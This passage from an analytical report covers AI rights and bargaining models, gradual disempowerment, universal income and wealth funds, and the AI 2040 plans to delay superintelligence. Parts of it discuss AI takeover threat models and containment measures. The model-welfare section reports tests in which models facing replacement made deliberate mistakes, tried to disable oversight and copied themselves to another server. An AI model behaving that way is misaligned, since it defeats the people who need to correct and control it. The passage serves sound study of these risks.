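Both sides might still do better by avoiding war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side then expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But a stronger AI would leave humans with much less. If it had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it would expect about 98 percent from fighting and would have no reason to let humans keep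 more than about 2 percent.

Humans could try to make war worse for an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack, and note that even an unreliable off switch would add to the AI's risk. These measures would work only while the AI depended on that production and couldn't disable the switch. They concede that rights wouldn't make any difference if an AI could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from people.

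### Who acts for humanity

The model treats humanity as one player and AI as another, as models of war often treat countries. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AI, because many copies of the first highly capable system could share the same goals and act together. People don't share goals in this way, and one company could start a war that nearly everyone else wanted to avoid.

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by replacing a disobedient AI. Replacing it has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war that would destroy the company's $500 billion value and cost everyone else $1,000 trillion. The company goes ahead because its expected loss is $500 million, which is less than its gain, but everyone else's expected loss is $1 trillion. A chipmaker could do similar damage by selling an AI the computing power it needed to stop depending on humans, since it would receive the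 full price and bear only a small part of the danger.

Salib and Goldstein reply that the purpose of law is to control individuals. Judges and police usually enforce the written law, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete AI a bank account unless the law requires it. This is a reasonable answer within one country, but other countries might refuse to grant the rights. Those countries could keep everything their AI produced instead of sharing the gains with it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI that works willingly might produce enough extra to make sharing worthwhile. If it didn't, countries that granted rights would be at a competitive disadvantage.

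### Whether rights could make AI more dangerous

An AI with property could use its wealth to become powerful enough to win a war against humans easily. Salib and Goldstein still think rights for AIs would reduce the danger overall, because war is practically certain in their model without those rights.

Whether granting AIs rights makes humanity safer depends on how likely war is without those rights. Suppose humans would have a 50 percent chance of winning an immediate war. Suppose also that granting rights would give a 60 percent chance of lasting peace and a 40 percent chance of a later war that humans would be sure to lose. If war is certain without rights, granting them raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent. But if war without rights is only 50 percent likely, humanity already has a 75 percent chance of survival, and granting rights lowers it to 60 percent.

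Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, because its rights would give it something to lose. The fine would depend on how much the offence helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, since there might be no immediate harm. AI would also have no right to reproduce or to keep its affairs fully private. These rules could preserve the balance between humans and AI for some time, but humans would have to detect violations by systems that might be cleverer than their inspectors.

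### When AI lives off human work

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI too strong for any human court to punish. In the main example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips wants zinc that humans own. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI might still limit what it takes, because people who expect to lose everything will stop producing zinc.

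Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, and s what it can take in each later period from the impoverished humans. Let T be what it gets per period from a tax that leaves people enough to keep working. If the AI gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the present one, taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ has to be at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it does not have to die. Some researchers want to give AI short-sighted goals so that it has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more destructive.

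The result requires T to be greater than s. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, which has the weakness already described. If the AI could replace the humans with machines and get 50 from their land in every later period, taxing the humans would never be the better choice, however patient the AI was.

Thompson also considers an AI with no lasting stake in humanity, which has only one chance to take what people own. If they produce a surplus, it will steal it, so they produce only enough to live on. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance and wait for them to make the goods. Thompson adapts this idea from research by the economist Peter Leeson on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Paying in advance is worthwhile when

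β ≥ I/E,

where E is the value of the goods, I is what the AI would get by ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to receiving the goods later instead of now. If E is 10 and I is 8, β has to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI would leave people alone, but they would remain poor.

People can refuse to work for the AI, but that protects only what they haven't yet made. The AI could still take their land or the metal in the ground. People would also need a form of payment that the AI couldn't take back, such as a cure they had already used.

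Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't escape, and the AI is impatient. The land example adds another route to disaster, since even a patient AI would take the land if it had a better use for it.

An order in which AI lives off human work could also be very stable without being good. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people and argues that it would give them healthcare and education if this raised their output. It would have no such reason to look after people too old or ill to work.

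### Rights for the AI's own sake

Basing AI rights on human safety gives little protection to an AI that can suffer but is too weak to threaten anyone. Salib and Goldstein avoid basing rights on suffering because philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. They also doubt that people would grant rights against their own interests out of kindness, given how people treat animals in factory farms. But factory farming also shows how badly beings that can suffer can be treated when they have no power to bargain.

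Salib and Goldstein think contracts might still benefit AI systems with interests of their own, because an AI may know better than humans what is good for it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents the autonomy they explicitly ask for, and eventually many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves, but notes that granting legal rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky.

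*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) considers digital minds that could gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. If society tried only to maximise total wellbeing, it might give these minds everything. The paper describes a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the human share would equal everything humans have today, and further growth would make them richer than they are now. The arrangement would still need something to stop the digital minds from taking the human share.

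Votes are harder to divide, because an AI that can copy itself can multiply its votes. In a country with 100 million human voters, a single AI that doubled its numbers every day would have a majority in 27 days. If each copy cost $10 to make and register, anyone with just over $1 billion could buy a majority.

The law could make all copies of an AI share one vote, but their owner might change each copy slightly and claim it was a new individual. It could instead reserve a fixed share of votes for AI, say 10 percent, but then whoever made copies fastest might control the whole share. Limits on copying would address the problem more directly, but they would restrict a freedom that humans regard as basic, which would be a serious harm if the AIs had moral status.

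AI systems might not need the vote to protect their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have secure property in countries where they can't vote, because governments benefit from dealing with them. This protection can fail, as when Mexico took over foreign oil companies in 1938. But if AI systems could vote and were a majority, they could legally abolish the property rights that protect humans.

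### Model welfare and legal personhood

Anthropic has taken some limited steps for the sake of its models, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. In August 2025 it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users in extreme cases. In October 2026 it announced a rule against abusing its models, which binds the company's customers but gives the models no right they could enforce in court.

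Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In an August 2025 essay he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous, partly because he thought it would feed people's delusions about AI. Concern for a model's welfare could also conflict with controlling it. Salib and Goldstein describe tests in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. The models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight and copied what they believed to be themselves to another server. A model that cared about its own welfare would have a further reason to resist control. This is a reason not to teach models to value themselves, but it is hardly a reason to let customers be cruel to them.

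Some lawmakers have moved to rule out rights for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from owning property. In 2017, by contrast, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Critics feared that manufacturers would use this status to escape liability. A law could prevent that by holding manufacturers liable as well as the robots.

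Where the law denies AI personhood, somebody could still promise to hold money for an AI, but the AI couldn't sue if that person kept the money. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI in this position can't count on gaining from trade, so it has as much reason to attack as it had before the promise.

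## Human ownership in an economy run by AI

Many people who expect AI to do nearly all the work assume that humans will still own the companies, elect the governments and receive the income. This would need no treaty or machine ruler, because existing law already gives an AI system's profits to whoever owns it. Most people would live roughly as pensioners and shareholders do now. But owners and voters might lose all real control once nothing depended on their work.

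### Why institutions have needed people

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political incentives, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because these people bring in money and can threaten those in charge. A state funded by taxes collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. It also needs soldiers who will obey it and enough consent to avoid a revolt. Companies need customers and workers, and a rival might hire those workers away, which is why software firms gave programmers high salaries and free meals.

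David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration", which emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. This explanation is probably too simple, since democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and they have children who work and pay taxes. There is no precedent yet for how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them were useful to it.

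### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society as AI replaces them in many small steps, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

As companies replace workers with cheaper AI, wages become a shrinking share of all income. People then account for less of the world's spending, so fewer businesses have a reason to serve them. Companies also let AI choose suppliers and investments, because those that wait for a human decision lose business. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a likely earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they may win the work even when their output no longer reflects human values.

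Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI can write books, recommend them and discuss them with readers, so an idea such as "it is selfish for humans to keep control" could spread widely without doing people any good.

The state changes last in this account, though all three changes could happen together. AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, and AI does the work of police and civil servants. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Elections continue, but citizens can no longer put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to serve.

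Each change speeds up the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media, a culture that admires AI makes it easier to hand over decisions, and a government that depends on AI revenue has a reason to loosen the rules. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the political effect of social media algorithms, which is weak support for this claim. Mass unemployment could start the spiral just as easily.

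A simple model shows how much the links between the three areas matter. Let x be the share of their original influence that people still have, and suppose it is the same in all three. If x shrinks at a rate of 1 percent a year, it takes 69 years to halve. If losses elsewhere raise that rate to

0.01 + 0.1(1 − x),

influence halves in about 23 years. It falls to a tenth in about 42 years, instead of 230.

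The links could also work in people's favour. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticises the argument, Tom Davidson asks why three areas that start out serving people wouldn't help one another to stay that way. If people in the model use their remaining influence to win back 0.2x(1 − x) a year, x settles at 0.9 instead of falling towards zero. The outcome depends on whether people repair the damage faster than it spreads.

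A loss of influence also has to be irreversible to count as a lasting end state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic way to regain it. People could still be numerous and prosperous in that state, and depending on AI wouldn't necessarily lead to it.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already earn most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work, which gives them little financial reason to educate people. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many suffer from the resource curse, meaning that they grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, despite their natural wealth.

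But the results vary greatly. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

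Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. Even these regions can fall into dependence after an economic shock, and may then struggle to get out.

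This is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AI arrives, but it doesn't prove that good institutions were the cause. A LessWrong commenter on *The intelligence curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, another of the series' examples, differ in too many other ways. Oil states also need people to run ministries and guard palaces, whereas AI could do both jobs. And unlike AI, oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do.

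The comparison does suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies rose towards the oil states' levels as income tax shrank, a government would depend much less on its people.

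### Whether owners could protect themselves

Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear, but points out that humans will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Owners can also have aligned AI invest for them and warn them when they are about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why the heads of leading states and AI companies would ignore such warnings. He therefore expects that if AI is aligned, a few people will end up with most of the power. He guesses that this concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though AI is aligned.

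Jan Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing real control of it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government raises or spends it. AI that serves an institution might likewise keep it running while its nominal leaders approve whatever the AI produces. Another commenter objects that British kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up power with those examples in mind. This history shows that a figurehead can keep his palace for centuries, but it is weaker evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

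Even leaders who understand the danger may accept it. In one reply to Davidson, a hypothetical person agrees to let AI take over after they have been rich and powerful for a hundred years. People who refuse such deals may fall behind in the meantime, as in the earlier growth examples.

Ordinary owners would fall behind in the same way, because they have to spend some of what they earn. Whether humanity as a whole loses its share depends on whether the owners whose wealth grows faster are rich humans or AI systems with their own property rights.

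The law has long protected the property of people who couldn't defend it themselves, such as children and frail pensioners. Davidson adds that property already depends completely on the state, so a move from wages to investment income doesn't increase that dependence. A commenter argues on Kulveit's behalf that theft does less harm to people who can still work, because they can live on their next salary, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In an economy run by AI, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

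Voters could act before they reach that point. Davidson thinks that gradual problems, unlike a coup, give people time to understand them and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Political resistance could interrupt that progress. In *A Piece of the Machine* (August 2026), the British MP Liam Byrne reported that American politicians from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to the Republican governor of Texas had called for a halt to new data centres. Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) reports a poll in which most Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock.

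Today's voters still have jobs and pay taxes, so politicians have good reason to listen to them. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on the use of AI now, before they lose the incentive to care for citizens. An early law would help only if later governments kept it.

### What a universal income would cost

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested funding one by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax base, according to Hogg (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

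Paying $10,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost

8.2 billion × $10,000 = $82 trillion a year.

The payments would total $82 trillion a year, about two thirds of current world output, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. At 20 percent, the tax would raise that much only if AI companies sold $410 trillion of services a year, more than three times current world output.

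Growth could make the payments affordable. The $82 trillion would fall to a tenth of world output if the economy grew almost sevenfold, which would take 65 years at 3 percent a year but only about seven years at 30 percent. But a fixed payment might then buy less of what people need, because AI companies with far more money would compete with them for land and energy. If the economy doubled every year for ten years, a fixed payment would fall from 68 percent of output to less than 0.1 percent. Setting the payment as a share of output would prevent that decline.

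With wages gone, the money for universal payments would have to come from companies and the owners of capital. Voters could demand such payments within their own country. Paying $10,000 a year to every American would cost about $3.4 trillion, or roughly 11 percent of American output. A worldwide payment would be harder to sustain, because the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, while most recipients would live elsewhere and couldn't vote in either country.

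Some AI leaders argue that a basic income would also maintain demand for what companies sell, but this is a poor reason for owners as a group to pay for it. If they pay $100 in tax and people spend it on their products, the owners get their $100 back but have given the products away. They would do better to make things for themselves and one another.

Fear of unrest is a stronger reason to pay, at least at first. Suppose the payments cost owners 10 percent of their income, and a revolt would cost them 50 percent. They gain by paying if stopping would carry more than a 20 percent chance of revolt. If AI surveillance and armed drones cut that chance to 5 percent, fear no longer gives them a reason to pay. The Intelligence Curse predicts that this will happen in autocracies and argues that threats of revolt are therefore unlikely to protect people there for long.

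Owners' generosity might be enough to provide for everyone else if the owners became extraordinarily rich. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a single investor who owns 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 percent of them, enough to give every person alive ten solar systems. But he warns that such wealth may never materialise and that rich people's generosity may not survive such a large change.

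### Shares instead of payments

People who own part of the AI industry would have a legal claim to its income and perhaps a say in how it operates. Knight reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favours giving citizens a stake in AI through public wealth funds or a share of computing power.

Sanders has proposed that the American government take half of the major AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), which opposes the idea, puts the value of that stake at about $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 per American. With a 4 percent return, it would pay each American a little over $800 a year, or everyone in the world about $34. The fund would have to grow enormously before anyone could live on the payments.

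Public ownership may also weaken public control. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may see a fund as insurance against regulation. A government that depended on their profits would lose money each time it restricted them.

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The host government would promise not to seize the companies, and the companies might spread their data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom hopes that powerful people everywhere would then have a personal reason to defend property rights, and that rival countries would have less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

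Bostrom compares his plan with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. By this measure his plan is slightly more equal, but people too poor to buy shares would get no direct stake from either. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

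Owning shares may also bring little control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If 1 percent of shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. He says the numbers are only an example and that votes should ideally be widely spread.

The promises that protect investors could also conflict with a universal income. Bostrom wants governments to rule out confiscatory taxes, though he expects them to tax profits normally. If most people owned few shares and needed large payments to live on, a government might have to choose between keeping its promise to investors and supporting its citizens.

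Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, when he hopes people with better AI advisers can design something more lasting.

### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people AI delegates, which would represent their interests and keep up with negotiations too fast or complicated for humans. A delegate could read every bill before parliament, warn its client about a clause that threatened her income and argue for a change. Davidson thinks giving everyone a delegate could solve many problems of political oversight.

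Delegates that serve their own clients perfectly could still leave everyone worse off. Imagine a company can remove the last human check from one of its decisions. Doing so would earn each of its 1,000 shareholders $10,000, but humanity would lose influence worth $100 million, or about a cent per person. Every shareholder's delegate would recommend it. After a million such decisions by different companies, each person would have lost about $12,000 worth of influence, and most would have gained nothing.

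The delegates could instead negotiate a rule that binds every company. Davidson expects AI to make such agreements easier, especially because there are few leading companies and states. One critic replies that the parties may still disagree about how to divide the gains, since there is often no obviously correct split.

People would also need delegates as capable as the AI working for governments and companies, and independent of both. If one company supplied most of them, it could influence millions of voters at once. Even an excellent delegate can't replace bargaining power its client has lost. It could tell a pensioner that the government planned to stop her payments and write the best possible objection, but she would still need a vote that could remove the government or an income the government couldn't take away.

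## Temporary arrangements: a verified delay and a long reflection

Some proposals delay the choice of an end state so that people can learn to make AI safe, or work out what kind of future they want, before doing anything irreversible. The delay has to last only until that work is done, but rivals, hidden projects or impatience could end it early. What people decide at the end of it may be permanent.

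The most detailed plan for a delay is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. The same nonprofit produced AI 2027, the takeover scenario that Buterin criticised. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

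### From the deal to the pause

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the recommended course, Plan A, year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal to China, which accepts partly because it is losing the race. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop all new training for about a year. Most other countries then join them in a body called the Consortium. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other isn't hiding more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

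Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Regulators slow progress whenever they lack high confidence in its safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research, so that outsiders can spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty, but they don't release their best models for anyone to download. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, the Consortium steers companies towards larger data centres instead of better algorithms, because people can't recall a published idea the way they can switch off a data centre.

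In the scenario, the best AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium keeps it at that level. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that safety at this stage depends on containment. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch one another. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

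Meanwhile, up to billions of these AIs work on alignment. People check their work closely at first and trust them with more of the work as the tests improve. In Alexander's best case, the AIs replace today's methods with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction.

### What people hand over in 2040

Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president still makes the day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. Countries and companies give their AIs different values, and the AIs bargain when those values conflict. Hamamoto adds that people eventually hand over so many institutions and machines to AI that they could no longer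 shut it down. The careful move to superintelligence begins at about the same time.

The delay therefore ends in a permanent arrangement that combines several of the candidates already described. Many AI systems check one another, and some also act as guardians against war and coups. The arrangement would be vulnerable to any flaw the AIs shared, because people would have given up the power to correct it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, puts the chance that the plan leads to many roughly equal AIs at about 70 percent. If those AIs could stop every coup and every missile launch, they would together be close to a singleton.

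Plan A spreads power more widely than a race would, though far from equally. Hamamoto reports that the United States gets 35 percent of the world's AI chips and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The average American's share is about 15 times that of someone who lives in neither country. Fees for using chips and robots fund a dividend for each American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, which the scenario calls a concession to political reality. The amounts depend on the American economy growing by about 50 percent in one year, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute finds very hard to believe.

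Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. For a race at full speed, his figures are 25 and 10 percent. His estimates imply that if Plan A prevents a takeover, the chance of a great future is about 58 percent. The authors put the chance that governments will follow Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent.

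### How long a treaty can last

*AI 2040* also describes a longer halt called Plan S. Governments ban research into more capable AI, the subject becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. In the versions its authors prefer, the world pauses AI development for several years, plans a safe way forward and then resumes. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes their view that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. They recommend Plan A because they would rather use the time to get alignment research from capable AI, though they admit that Plan S might be better.

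Past arms agreements give them some support. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years before the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two. Alexander has other reasons for haste. He says the team estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the treaty should achieve its purpose before then. Better chips and algorithms will also make secret projects easier to hide, and a longer wait leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

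Lifland guesses that the deal has a 35 to 40 percent chance of collapsing or becoming badly impaired within five years, equivalent to 8 to 10 percent a year. At that rate, the deal would have a 33 to 39 percent chance of surviving from 2029 to 2040, and a 5 to 8 percent chance of lasting thirty years. The authors hope that improvements in AI will lower the risk by making cheating harder, for example through reliable lie detectors.

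A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that Plan A needs 11 years, including five with AI at the level of top experts, and that each of those five years carries a 5 percent chance of losing control. Plan S needs 30 years but avoids that risk. Let h be the yearly chance that the treaty collapses, and count any early collapse as a failure. The chances of success are

Plan A: (1 − h)^11 × 0.95^5

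Plan S: (1 − h)^30

| Yearly risk of collapse | Plan A succeeds | Plan S succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73% | 86% |
| 1.3% | 67% | 68% |
| 3% | 55% | 40% |
| 9% | 27% | 6% |

With these numbers, Plan S is better only if the yearly risk of collapse is below about 1.3 percent. Lifland's estimate is well above that, but it also implies that Plan A would probably fail.

The model assumes that AI systems doing research can achieve in a few years what people alone would need decades to do, and some critics reject this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks such research, if done honestly, would probably conclude that superintelligence built with anything like modern methods is too dangerous, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some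 hope in trying Plan A, because the evidence it produced might convince leaders to switch to Plan S.

The treaty might also become more durable with time. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thinks the world could become more peaceful and democratic over the next century, by as much as Europe has since 1926. If the United States and China got along as well as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development far more safely. That is a reason to want a very long halt, but the halt would have to survive the decades before relations improved.

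### Research that could undo the limits

Other critics worry about the research that Plan A makes public. In the same discussion, one argued that limits on large data centres won't protect anyone if researchers publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would allow only people with security clearances to do advanced AI research, and make it a serious crime for them to spread what they learned. An author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a method, and each could use it in secret.

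The authors expect openness to slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will get for free. But Romeo Dean, who led their work on verification, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

A sceptical commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold with that regulation. In the commenter's imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the AI has also become cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it has complained to India, several other companies have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so everyone drops the matter.

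That would not be enough for a long halt. According to the draft treaty, the computation needed for a given level of AI has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. Over ten years, it would still fall 243-fold (3^5) at half that pace, but only threefold at a tenth of it.

Some of the critics would therefore limit the supply of chips and let research continue. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on *AI 2040*, calls this variant Plan A* and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The sceptical commenter thinks governments are better at controlling machines than ideas, and would go further by dismantling the chip factories, an option raised earlier for a permanent ban. If the deal then failed, rebuilding the factories would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new one. One of the authors said this might be as good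 as Plan A or better.

His reservation was that a secret project would matter more in a world with few chips. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) when the deal begins and 60 billion in 2034. A country that hid 1 percent of the original chips would have only about 0.005 percent of the total by then, compared with 1 percent if nobody built any more.

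### Data centres as dry tinder

The same growth would make a failed treaty more dangerous. Tom Davidson compares the extra computing power to dry tinder because it could turn a slow race into a very fast one. With 60 billion H100-equivalents, the world could in principle complete a training run in under two days that would have taken all its chips a year when the deal began. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the danger depends mainly on how much people know about alignment when the race restarts, and that they would know more by then.

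The scenario's main safeguard is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which is similar to the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are close to its rival's forces. If the deal fails, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them. But the two sides would have to destroy more than 99.5 percent of the world's chips to return to the original 280 million. Destroying 99 percent would leave 600 million.

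*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a country might use this arrangement for other purposes. If the American economy came to depend on chips more than China's did, China could gain by triggering the destruction. Governments would also find it hard to tell when to trigger it, as they would under MAIM.

The deal also has no fixed procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. An author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that any procedure would be hard to agree on, because China would want access to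 American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept.

Privacy would suffer too. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario permits up to 100,000 H100-equivalents on which companies keep no record of users' requests, 100 million with a partial privacy guarantee and 100 billion with none. If companies used their full allowances, about 99.9 percent of AI computing would have no privacy guarantee, while people relied on AI for almost everything. The author answered that governments could abuse AI more easily under every alternative except Plan S, and that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of computing were private.

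### First steps towards pacing

No government has adopted anything like Plan A. The closest request from inside the industry was Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so.

A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested ways for the United States to start alone. The government could briefly stop companies from improving their most advanced models. It could then require them to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety research, because a company would gain little from work it had to share with its competitors. Alternatively, the government could let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine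 months old.

For the long term, the group prefers a legal limit on risk, with independent assessors inside each company. In its example, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that would mean allowing each a risk of about 1 percent a month. At that rate the combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months, so the limit would have to fall quickly for the arrangement to last much longer without exceeding that total.

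Calls for pacing continued in the autumn. Hamamoto reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee that by some estimates the leading laboratories use around half their computing power for AI research and development. He argued that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race significantly and free chips for safety research and useful products.

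### The long reflection

A delay like Plan A gives people time to make superintelligence safe, but they would still have to decide what to do with it. In Alexander's account, the superintelligences of the 2040s solve the philosophical problems that have solutions and help governments plan humanity's future in space. One of the scenario's authors conceded in the online discussion that AI may not be good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

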